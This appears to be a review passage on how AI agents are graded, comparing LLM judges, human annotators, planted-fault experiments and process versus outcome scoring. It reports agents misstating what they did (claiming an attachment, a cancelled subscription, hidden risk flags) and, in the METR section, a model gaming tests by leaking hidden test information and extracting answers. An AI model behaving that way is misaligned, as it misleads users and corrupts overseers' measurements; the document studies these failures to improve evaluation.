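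AJ-Bench mainly tests outcome grading. Its labels record whether a run, or an item in a search result, was correct, but not which step went wrong. For 27 of the search runs, the labels come from a majority vote of six language models rather than from people.

The results are still relevant to process grading because they show how much worse a judge performs when it can't verify a claim. But inspecting the environment after the run can reveal facts the agent didn't have. Such an inspection can show whether a claim was true, but not whether the agent was justified in making it.

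### What government institutes found when they read traces

Government bodies that test AI models have also compared automated judges with people. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which institutes from Singapore, Japan, Korea, the United Kingdom and elsewhere tested agents together. One part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages to test whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some requests were openly malicious, some led the agent to hidden malicious instructions, and some were ordinary but easy to handle unsafely.

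Two language models judged the full traces of two agents, and human annotators labelled the same traces. The judges' verdicts were on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the annotators. The larger judge and the annotators disagreed about whether the agent had passed in 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. For the smaller judge, whose developer claims support only for English, the range was 23% to 41%. These rates leave out some differences. If an annotator decided that an agent had partly carried out a harmful request and the judge decided that the agent had fully carried it out, both verdicts were failures and counted as agreement.

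Seah and colleagues give two common reasons for the disagreements. Sometimes the judge misunderstood the task, such as when it classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign. Other times, the judge and the annotator agreed that the task was malicious but disagreed about how much compliance counted as failure. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. Human annotators failed these agents for partial compliance, while some judges passed them because they had not completed the harm.

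The judges also contradicted themselves. In one case, a judge wrote that the agent had started carrying out a malicious task but labelled the run an "outright refusal". An evaluator who collected only the labels would have missed the contradiction.

The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Better test design could prevent some of their mistakes. The prompt asked the judge to decide whether each task was malicious, which the organisers already knew. France's institute wrote a version that omitted this question and asked only how the agent had behaved. This change makes sense for any judge, because a wrong answer to an unnecessary question can lead to a wrong verdict.

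Human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same run was harmful, and some were more willing than others to mark a difficult case as impossible to assess. They also disagreed about what the tasks allowed, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A 15% discrepancy between the judge and the human labels therefore doesn't mean that the judge was wrong in 15% of cases. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a pass for each ambiguous task before labelling starts.

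The institutes looked beyond pass or fail partly because a trace can reveal unsafe reasoning even if the run ends without harm, and can distinguish an agent that refused a malicious request from one that tried to comply and failed because a tool broke. Annotators also recorded whether each agent's reasoning, actions and final message matched. All three matched in at least 84% of runs, but the two agents passed only about 46% and 23% of the safety tests on average, so an agent can be consistent while doing something it should have refused.

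In another part of the exercise, agents failed at cybersecurity puzzles in two different ways. On the harder set of puzzles, one agent reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in about 81% of its failed attempts. Doubling the limit hardly improved its success rate, which suggests that a shortage of tokens wasn't the main problem. The other agent usually gave up long before reaching the limit. A developer can't tell from the success rate alone whether an agent needs a higher token limit, a better search strategy or more persistence.

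### Claims and actions in the Singapore–Korea study

Institutes in Singapore and Korea followed this with a narrower test in June 2026. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three agents 12 routine office and customer service tasks that involved confidential information. Nobody tried to trick the agents into leaking it. The researchers graded correctness and safety separately, because an agent can finish a task and still send private data to the wrong person, or seem safe only because it failed before it could leak anything.

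The study replaced a general verdict with 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, worded as factually as possible, which leaves the judge less to interpret. For example, a criterion might say that no email disclosed an API key (a password that lets one program use another), rather than "sensitive information". If the agent never sent the email, the criterion doesn't apply, and the study reports how often this happened. In one set of runs, 19.1% of the safety criteria for one agent did not apply, so its safety score of 80.2% covers only the situations it reached.

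People then reviewed a 10% sample of the traces to check how the judge had applied the criteria. Baek and colleagues report that the judge's interpretation had gaps, but that it generally detected when an agent claimed to have done something it had not. For example, one agent wrote in a welcome email that it had attached the employee handbook. The judge checked the arguments of the email tool, found no attachment and marked the criterion as failed.

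A refund case from the study shows why the judge needs both the agent's thoughts and its messages. A customer asked for a refund on a faulty headset, but her profile carried internal warnings about her risk level and past refunds. The policy required the agent to pass her case to a supervisor without revealing the warnings. The agent stated this rule correctly in its thoughts, then listed the warnings in its reply to her. It later recorded that it had informed her "without revealing internal risk flags".

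Baek and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge a run by what the agent sent, regardless of what it said it understood. The agent's thoughts are still useful for diagnosis because they show that it knew the rule and failed to apply it. Repeating the rule in its instructions would probably not solve the problem.

The scores also depended on the test setup. The two institutes used the same tasks, agents, criteria and judge model, but built their software independently. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one agent met every criterion in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's version and 35.0% in Korea's. The judge wasn't necessarily less accurate in one version, because differences in how the simulated user and the tools behaved may have changed what the agent did. Either way, an evaluator who compares two agents needs to run both in the same environment.

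## Experiments that plant known faults to test graders

Human labels are slow to collect and sometimes wrong. A researcher can avoid both problems by taking a correct run and deliberately adding a fault. For example, if they delete the eligibility check from the headphones refund, they know what the fault is and where it is without asking an annotator. If a judge flags the altered run, they can also check whether it flags the original.

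Since the 1970s, software engineers have planted small bugs in working programs to see whether their tests catch them. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine ways to damage an agent's trace, such as corrupting an argument or cutting the run off halfway, but reports results only for damaged text.

### Faults written into good traces

Kim and colleagues tested TRACE on runs from GTA, a benchmark of questions that agents answer with tools such as a calculator and an image reader. GTA supplies one correct, human-checked run per question. A language model reordered the tool calls where the task allowed it, then rewrote runs to include a needless step, an invented fact, or a broken tool followed by a recovery. Three models checked every rewritten run, and the final set of 761 includes only runs that all three accepted. A person inspected samples of the models' checks and agreed with 98.79% of them.

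The table compares judges that read the whole trace at once with the same judges using TRACE, which adds the evidence bank. Each figure is the percentage of verdicts that matched the planted labels.

| Judge | Needless steps | Ungrounded thoughts | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.08 → 94.64 | 89.68 → 95.21 | 98.83 → 99.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.45 → 94.24 | 94.42 → 95.40 | 97.95 → 97.03 |
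| o3-mini | 90.24 → 94.09 | 94.68 → 94.69 | 96.59 → 96.91 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.55 → 90.03 | 88.95 → 95.97 | 98.23 → 98.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.67 → 70.46 | 89.59 → 93.78 | 78.98 → 85.28 |

TRACE helped every judge find unnecessary steps. Its effect on detecting ungrounded thoughts ranged from 7 points for Llama-3.3-70B to almost nothing for o3-mini. The evidence bank may not account for all of the improvement, because TRACE also has judges assess one thought at a time, which could help even without the bank.

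Adaptivity scores hardly changed, except with the smallest judge. The test was also too easy to reveal much, because the prompt that generated these cases required the agent to recover after the broken tool. A judge that called every response adaptive would score close to 100%, so a high score doesn't show that the judge would notice an agent that gave up.

On a second dataset, whose runs contain no thoughts, TRACE made little difference to the four stronger judges. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 86.08% to 85.75%, and the other three gained less than two points. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 44.61% to 64.05%. A judge that always answered "none" would have scored 51%, because 374 of the 735 runs had no needless steps.

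The accuracy figures for ungrounded thoughts have a similar problem. Most thoughts in the test were sound, so a judge could score well by approving everything. An evaluator needs separate results for faulty and clean runs to know whether a judge detects faults.

### The support desk experiment

Mohammadi designed an experiment around that comparison, using the simulated support desk that supplied the tools in the refund example. A fixed script handles every request correctly, whether the request calls for a full refund, a refund minus a restocking fee, or escalation.

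A program then makes one edit to a correct run and replays the calls, so the simulated desk produces the tool results in the damaged run. In TRACE, by contrast, a language model rewrote runs to damage them. Mohammadi planted six types of fault, with 50 examples of each, and added 100 clean runs, for a total of 400 traces.

| Fault | The edit | Is the outcome still right? | Does the reply change? |
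|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Always | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | Always | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without checking eligibility | Only if there is no fee | No |
| Ignored result | Refunds the full price when the check authorised less | Never | No |
| Early stop | Stops before refunding or escalating, and asks the customer to wait | Never | Yes |
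| Invented promise | Adds an unsupported sentence to the reply | Always | Yes |

A correct outcome here means the right refund or escalation, regardless of the reply's wording. A run that issues the right refund but promises the customer a courier nobody has booked still counts as correct.

Two of the five judges used Qwen2.5 14B. One saw only the request and the reply, and the other saw every step and had to check each one. The third judge used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also checked each step. The fourth took a majority vote over three samples from the 14B step judge, and the fifth was the rule checker.

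### Recall and paired discrimination

A judge's recall can look good simply because it flags many runs, including clean ones. Paired discrimination corrects for this by subtracting the flag rate on the clean twins:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean twins flagged = (F − C) / n

F is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, C is the number in which it flags only the clean twin, and n is the total number of pairs. A perfect judge has a Δ of 1, while a judge that flags every run has a Δ of 0 despite its recall of 100%.

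The reply-only judge looks much worse when its results on faulty runs are compared with its results on their clean twins. Without that correction, it seems good at finding serious faults, because it flagged 84% of the faults that broke the outcome and 45% of those that left it intact. The comparison covers the 251 of the 300 faults that had twins in the set of 100 clean runs.

| | Outcome broken | Outcome intact |
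|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs flagged | 105 of 125 (84%) | 79 of 175 (45%) |
| Pairs available | 84 | 167 |
| Only the faulty run flagged | 33 | 10 |
| Only the clean twin flagged | 0 | 2 |
| Δ | +0.393 | +0.048 |

All 33 pairs in the first column are early stops, where the reply tells the customer to wait. The 10 pairs in the second column are invented promises. The other four types of fault leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received identical text for both runs in a pair. It gave identical verdicts, so Δ was 0.

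The judge's recall on those four types still ranged from 34% to 76%, because it was more likely to flag some kinds of request than others, even in clean runs. It flagged 23 of 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated because of an expired period, a non-refundable item or someone else's order. The program could plant a skipped check or an ignored result only in refund cases, so these two faults had the highest recall. The judge's prompt included an instruction not to treat unseen steps as evidence of a fault.

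In a later session with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the same prompt gave a recall of 20% to 26% on those four types. Recall changed by up to 54 percentage points even though the judge's input was the same, while Δ stayed at zero.

| Judge | Recall | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 67% | 0% | +0.602 |
| 14B, reply only | 61% | 33% | +0.163 |
| 14B, every step | 86% | 0% | +0.829 |
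| 8B, every step | 99% | 100% | −0.012 |
| 14B, every step, three votes | 84% | 1% | +0.813 |

The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs as faulty, including every clean one, so it had the highest recall but could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. Its F1 score was still 0.85 because three quarters of the runs were faulty. It also named the correct step in 222 of its 297 correct flags, so locating faults well in faulty runs doesn't show that a judge can recognise a clean run.

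The rule checker, which doesn't read prose, caught every example of four fault types but no invented promises or wrong tools. An added rule requiring the script's exact sequence caught all 50 wrong-tool faults without flagging a clean run. But when a real agent handled the requests, that rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once.

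Voting across three samples made the step judge three times slower with no measurable benefit. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three samples had flagged the run.

### False promises in the reply

The step judge caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, but only 9 of the 50 invented promises. Each invented promise was one of four sentences. The judge flagged the one about a voucher all 8 times it appeared, and the other three a total of once in 42 runs.

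In one run, the reply included a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription linked to the order, though no subscription appeared in any tool result. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it, so in those cases it had not overlooked the end of the trace.

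This is a good reason to grade the reply separately, with the questions about messages in the logical consistency checklist, although Mohammadi did not test a separate check.

### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The two 14B judges were given different instructions and shown different material, so either difference could explain the gap between them. Mohammadi therefore published predictions and then ran all four combinations. The table gives Δ for the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, this time with a twin for every fault.

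| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Sees every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

Instructions don't help a judge that can't see the agent's steps. When the judge can see them, instructions matter more for some faults than for others. Even when told to judge only the reply, the judge flagged all 100 refunds with a skipped check or a wrong amount. It also flagged 32 of 50 invented arguments, but only 6 of 50 wrong tools, which didn't harm the customer in this test.

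For the 100 faults that changed the reply, showing the steps to a judge told to check each step raised Δ only from +0.49 to +0.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither instruction solved the problem of invented promises.

### Precision when faults are rare

Three quarters of the runs in this experiment were faulty, but an agent in regular use may fail far less often. The share of flags that are correct then depends heavily on the false alarm rate:

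precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of faulty runs, r is the judge's recall and f is the share of clean runs that the judge flags. Suppose a team grades 10,000 runs, of which 5% are faulty.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged (of 500) | Clean runs flagged (of 9,500) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 307 | 3,135 | 0.09 |
| Every step, no false alarms | 428 | 0 | 1.00 |
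| Every step, 3.6% false alarms | 428 | 344 | 0.55 |

About one in eleven of the reply-only judge's flags would point to a real fault. The step judge has two rows because its false alarm rate is uncertain. It flagged none of 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate extends up to 3.6%, and at that rate nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

More clean runs would narrow the range. If the judge passed about 740 without a false alarm, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would fall to 0.5% and the lowest plausible precision would rise to 0.90. A script can generate clean runs with almost no effort, so a test like this could include far more.

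### The same method with medical records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied paired discrimination to agents that look up patients' results and order drugs and tests in a simulated records system. The study tested six judges, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 416 faulty runs made from 193 clean ones. Faults included the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high and a skipped laboratory check. Most of the clean runs (137) came from real agents rather than a script. Another 60 runs with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, confirmed that the judges weren't simply reacting to signs of editing.

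The table shows the average results as the judges, told to check each step, received more of the trace.

| What the judge sees | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | +0.46 | +0.16 | 39% |
| Also the tool results | +0.81 | +0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's thoughts | +0.81 | +0.59 | 6% |

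As in the support desk experiment, judges who saw only the final answer couldn't detect faults that left it unchanged. Here they also missed faults that changed the answer. A request to wait looks unfinished, but a judge needs the record to tell a wrong laboratory value from the right one.

Adding the agent's thoughts gave no overall benefit and lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. With the full trace, misreported values were the hardest fault to detect (Δ = 0.45). A review of 40 runs that judges had passed as safe found nine explanations in which the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the record. Judges at the support desk similarly accepted invented promises, which suggests that an evaluator should state explicitly that a false claim to the user is enough to fail a run.

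The medical study also shows that an 8B judge can be more selective than the one that flagged nearly everything. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of the same size, reached a Δ of 0.67 with false alarms on 13% of clean runs. Specialist training didn't guarantee better judgments. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, scored below the general model (0.73 against 0.81) and missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

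The rule checker found every skipped laboratory check but no wrong medical codes, while the judges found 95% of each. Combining the checker with a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of all faults, compared with 71% for the checker alone and 87% for the vote alone. The strongest judge's flags would be less reliable if faults were rare, with 63% correct if 5% of runs were faulty and only a quarter correct if 1% were.

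### How planted faults differ from an agent's own

The exact figures from the support desk apply to one environment and two small models. The differences between the planted faults and real mistakes may be a bigger limitation. Each damaged run has a single fault, whereas an agent's first mistake often causes others. Keeping the original reply also left a clue in 75 runs, because the agent paid the full price but told the customer the lower, authorised amount. A real agent that overpays would probably report the amount it paid.

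To see what faults arise naturally, Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 requests. The rule checker and outcome check found 13 faulty runs, all of them early stops. The step judge caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution, whereas the planted stops always ended with the same request to wait. Thirteen runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the same model was both agent and judge, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the planted test overstates how well the judge catches early stops. Neither check could detect wrong tools or invented promises, so the agent may have made those mistakes too.

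Researchers can also plant faults without editing the trace. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges on long computer tasks, changes one requirement in the user's request so that a successful run no longer satisfies it. This gives realistic near misses, but according to the paper, they don't represent loops, crashes or gradual drift.

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) restarted an agent at a random step, told it to make a particular error, then let it continue, so the later steps show how an agent behaves after a mistake. Some labels may be wrong, because the paper blamed the planted error whenever the run failed, and some runs might have failed anyway. Random placement is also unrealistic, since the decisive error tends to come early in Who&When, a collection of 184 real failures with human labels. A grader's score for locating randomly placed faults may therefore not carry over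 to real failures.

*Aegis* (2025) offers some evidence that planted failures are realistic. It compared the text of its planted failures with two collections of real ones, and the planted and real sets differed about as much as the two real sets differed from each other. But similar text doesn't mean that the faults are equally easy to find. In such a comparison, the headphones refund would probably look almost identical with or without its eligibility check.

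## Studies that compare process grades with outcomes

When a process grade and an outcome grade disagree, the agent may have been lucky or unlucky, or one of the grades may be wrong. Studies that compare them on the same runs have to separate these explanations.

### The four combinations

| | Right outcome | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sound process | The agent checks eligibility and refunds the authorised $80 | The agent checks eligibility, but the service works from stale data and the company pays twice |
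| Faulty process | The agent skips the check and refunds $80, which happens to be right | The agent skips the check and refunds $80 when only $68 was due |

The two mixed cases each have several possible explanations.

| Grades | Possible explanation | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outcome, faulty process | Luck | This order had no restocking fee | Rerun the agent on an order with a fee |
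| | Lenient test | The test checks the payment and ignores a false promise in the reply | List what the test covers |
| | Mistaken process grade | The agent took a valid route that the grader did not expect | Have a person read the run |
| Wrong outcome, sound process | Broken environment | The simulated customer leaves before the agent can act | Read the logs and rerun |
| | Strict test | The test accepts only one of two valid solutions | Compare the test with the task description |
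| | Mistaken process grade | The judge overlooked a wrong order number | Have a person read the run |

A simple count of disagreements mixes all of these together, so it can't show how often agents were lucky.

### Voiding successes on τ-bench

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. A successful run kept its success only if it also passed six checks. Four were the consistency checks on policy, actions and data described earlier. The other two asked whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. If U is 1 for a success and each I is 1 for a passed check, the new score is:

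U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × … × I₆

A single zero therefore voids the success.

| Model | Domain | Success rate | After voiding | Share of successes voided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

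Voiding moved Mistral from ahead of Kimi to behind it in the retail domain but did not change the order in the airline domain. GPT-5 led throughout.

Some of the voided successes would have harmed a customer. In one, the customer agreed to pay $69 and Mistral charged $209. Others were milder, though the rule treats them the same way. In one of these, Kimi said basic economy tickets can't be changed and left out an exception for cabin upgrades.

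Cao and colleagues then read all 131 voided successes from the airline domain and confirmed 124 (95%), which is good evidence that most of the judge's flags were correct. In one of the seven false alarms, the judge had mistaken the agent's explicit refusal for an approval. They read only flagged runs, so the number of faulty successes the judge missed is unknown, and the true share could be higher.

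The reading also exposed faults in the benchmark. GPT-5 received full marks for the run in which the simulated customer ended the conversation before GPT-5 could book her new flight. The task's written criteria only forbade cancelling or changing her existing reservation, but the scoring program also required an unchanged database, so GPT-5 would have failed if it had made the permitted booking.

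This makes the count of 124 harder to interpret. The simulator's stop signal caused execution errors in four of Mistral's runs, but none of the three false alarms listed for Mistral has that cause. Those four runs may have contained other violations. Even so, the share of voided successes does not measure only how agents behave.

GPT-5 was also both the judge and one of the agents, and it lost the smallest share of its successes, so it may have favored its own runs. In the manual reading, the judge's flags were about equally accurate for all three models (94% to 95%). GPT-5 evidently did not flag more false faults in the other models' runs, but it may have missed more real ones in its own. Researchers could test this by using a judge from another developer or by having people read a sample of the successes that GPT-5 approved.

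### Scoring coding runs against a merged reference

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, graded coding agents without a judge. Their team, from Microsoft and the University of Illinois, ran the open-source agent OpenHands with eight models on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent fixes a real bug and a set of tests decides whether it succeeded. Instead of relying on a single reference trace, they merged several passing runs into one:

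1. Fixed rules label each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping). The label depends on what came before. Reading a file is exploration before any edit, but reading it again after editing it is verification.
2. A program merges five passing runs of the same task into a graph. Equivalent actions, such as the same search made with two different commands, become a single point. Runs that start alike share a path until they diverge, so each complete path is one known way to solve the task.
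3. The program compares a new run with the graph. A run is never part of its own reference.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and has six parts:

| Part | Weight |
|---|---|
| How much of the best-matching path the run covers | 25% |
| Coherence: forward progress, with deductions for backtracking and blind retries | 25% |
| How many of the reference's stages the run includes | 18% |
| How closely the order of stages matches | 12% |
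| Whether individual steps match in roughly the right order | 10% |
| Whether the run passed the tests | 10% |

Of 1,136 passing runs on 47 tasks, 229 (20.2%) scored at least 70, which Sahoo and colleagues call ideal. Another 785 (69.1%) scored between 47 and 70 and count as solid. The remaining 122 (10.7%) scored below 47, and the paper calls these lucky passes. A program sorted them into five kinds:

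| Kind | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent kept trying until something worked |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | The tests accepted a partial fix |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent finished within eight steps and tested nothing |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | The agent used a sound approach that the reference lacked |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent searched at length without focus |

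The label "lucky" doesn't fit some of these runs. The grader misjudged the 15 divergent runs, and leaving them out lowers the rate to 9.4%. In one of them, the agent reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix in 14 steps, but scored only 37. The excessive explorers were wasteful rather than lucky. For example, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix, saw the tests pass at step 43 and then explored for another 57 steps.

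Two of the other runs raise doubts about the outcome grade. They come from a task in the Python library requests that accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. According to the paper's case studies, GPT-5.3-Codex only wrote a script that reproduces the bug, and GPT-4.1 searched for 34 steps without making an edit. Both runs passed. A run that leaves the source code unchanged should fail any test that detects the bug, so the explanation is either a faulty test or an edit missing from the log, not luck on the agent's part.

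All eight models rank differently by average quality score than by pass rate. The share of passes classed as lucky ranges from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks third by pass rate but sixth by quality, and nearly half of its lucky passes were short runs with no testing. GPT-4o rises from last to third, but its average covers only the 34.9% of its runs that passed, and a developer would also have to deal with the failed runs. It stayed third on the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once, so an easier set of tasks probably doesn't explain its position.

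### A score tuned to predict passing

The study uses two scores. One combines four measures, with weights chosen to best separate passing runs from failing ones in a pilot set of 278 runs. The tiers come from the other score, shown in the table above, which has different weights. This makes the circularity less direct than if the tiers came from the first score.

The second score still depends on outcomes in two ways. Every passing run gets 10 points for passing, and the cutoff comes from the first score. In the pilot, a first score of 46.4 best separated passes from failures. Sahoo and colleagues rounded this up to 47 and used it as the cutoff for the second score. A passing run therefore counts as lucky if its steps earn fewer than 37 of the 90 points available for process.

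A cutoff chosen for one score has no special meaning on another, so the 10.7% depends on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. Because of the tuning, a lucky pass is roughly a passing run that resembles failing runs. That is a good reason to read the run, but it doesn't prove that the process was faulty. Any score that predicts passing imperfectly will put some passing runs on the wrong side of the cutoff, even if every agent worked soundly. Human annotators checked the step-type labels, but not whether the 122 runs were really flawed.

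Despite the tuning, the first score also worked on runs outside the pilot, where a randomly chosen passing run scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 77% of the time. Orderly work and success therefore go together. Comparing each run with individual passing runs and keeping the best match did slightly better, at about 81%. The advantage of merging is therefore in diagnosis rather than prediction, since the graph shows where a run left every known path.

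The lucky rate also depends on which passing runs are used as references. It was 8.3% when Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the references from a different selection of passing runs, and rose to 9.2% when they excluded lucky passes from those references.

### Why the two rates differ

Improper success was several times as common among the customer service agents as among the coding agents, but the rates aren't comparable because the studies looked for different faults. Cao and colleagues looked for broken rules and false statements, while Sahoo and colleagues looked for wasted, missing and disordered steps. An agent that lied to the user could still score as ideal on the coding measure if it worked in perfect order. An agent could also run ten pointless searches and keep its success on τ-bench, provided it was honest and followed the rules.

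The standards also differ in strictness. A single violation voids a success on τ-bench, but a coding run counts as lucky only if its total score is low. If Sahoo and colleagues had accepted only ideal runs, they would have rejected 80% of passes instead of 11%. They also left out 13 of their 60 tasks because too few runs passed to build a reference, which probably removed many of the hardest tasks. The two studies have no model in common.

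Voiding and averaging suit different purposes. Suppose a grader applies six checks to two refund runs. In the first run, the agent pays without authorisation but passes the other five checks. In the second, the agent pays correctly but makes two small misstatements about the policy and the order.

| Run | Average | With voiding |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0 |
| Two small misstatements | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0 |

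Averaging ranks the run with the unauthorised payment higher because politeness and accurate data raise its average. Voiding prevents this but can't distinguish the two runs.

Voiding also requires a more accurate judge, because false alarms accumulate. If each of six checks wrongly fails 2% of clean runs, and the errors are independent, voiding rejects 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%, of clean runs. Averaging the six checks instead would lower the mean score of clean runs by only 2%. Cao and colleagues suggest that future work weight violations by operational risk. A simpler compromise is to void a run only for violations that would make its result unacceptable, such as an unauthorised payment, and to report how many other violations occurred.

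### When cheating decides the result

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, found in June that its estimate of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

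| Runs with cheating count as | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Neither (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given here |

The middle row comes from R&D World, which adds that METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, so the higher estimates are based on very little data. The lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

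The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest for the same agent and submissions. A grader that checked only whether the answers were right would have produced the highest estimate.

None of the three rules measures what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with answers it extracted. Excluding the cheating runs removed the data for several long tasks. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may result from the test itself.

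### The case for grading outcomes

Anthropic argued in its January 2026 guidance that agents find valid paths their designers did not foresee. This argument becomes stronger as agents improve, because a list of proper steps contains only the approaches its designer thought of. The more inventive the agent, the more often the list will penalise good work. The 15 divergent but valid coding runs show that merging references doesn't fully solve this. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, although it suggests having a judge assess whether the agent's steps were successful and safe.

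Anthropic recommends that the task description make clear everything a grader checks. An agent that skips a check before a payment has not disobeyed an instruction if it was never told to run that check, so penalizing it may be unfair.

A judge that reads whole traces also costs more than a program that compares a refund with the authorised amount, and its grades vary more. An evaluator with a fixed budget could spend the difference on more tests.

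Running more tests may also be a better way to expose a bad process than reading traces. If skipping a check is dangerous, it should eventually lead to a wrong payment, so the evaluator can add more orders where the check matters, such as those with restocking fees. Repeating each test also helps. Anthropic distinguishes the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts from the chance of succeeding in all k. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so the second measure soon reveals an unreliable method.

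The argument for relying on repeated trials is persuasive when the outcome test covers everything that matters, but repetition can't reveal a fault that the test doesn't cover. For example, a false statement about a return policy doesn't change the database, so a test that checks only the database will miss it every time. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts 58% of the time, but it did so without any violation only 24% of the time.

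Outcome tests also can't include every unusual case, and the first one they miss may cause permanent harm. Some procedures matter even if the result is right, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening her order. An outcome grader sometimes needs the trace to decide whether a success is genuine, as in the METR example.

The right choice therefore depends on the task.

| Task | What to grade | Reason |
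|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in a private copy of a program that has thorough tests | The outcome | Many routes are valid, and mistakes along the way do little harm |
| Issue a refund or open a private record | The outcome and any required checks | The checks protect people even when the result is right |
| Solve a problem whose hidden answer the agent might reach | The outcome, after looking for cheating | A copied answer is not evidence of ability |
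| Write a research report | The report and whether its sources support it | No simple test can establish that the whole report is right |

The objection about cost is also weaker for process grades that don't need a judge, because programs can check for a missing step or score the structure of a run very cheaply.

### Whether process grades predict anything further

If two runs both succeed, the better process grade should indicate something useful that the outcome does not. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether runs with higher grades are better examples for training another model.

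Their score uses seven measures that a program calculates from the log. Some track whether the agent narrows its search to fewer files and more focused outputs. Another uses a word list to check whether each action matches the intention the agent stated just before it. The rest cover the variety of tools the agent uses, when it makes its first real edit, how it responds to errors, and obvious faults such as repeated failing commands.

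Li and colleagues kept a measure only if it tended to rank a passing run above a failing run on the same task. In a collection of 413,278 records, the share of successful runs rose from 54.1% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 86.9% in the highest, partly because of this selection.

The training experiment is more informative because it used only successful runs. Li and colleagues chose several sets of 1,024 runs from a pool of 38,382, trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on each set, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

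| Training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest-scoring | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Without obvious faults | 25.2% |
| High-scoring, with the same lengths as the random set | 27.0% |
| Highest-scoring | 27.6% |
| Chosen by a GPT-4o judge | 28.4% |

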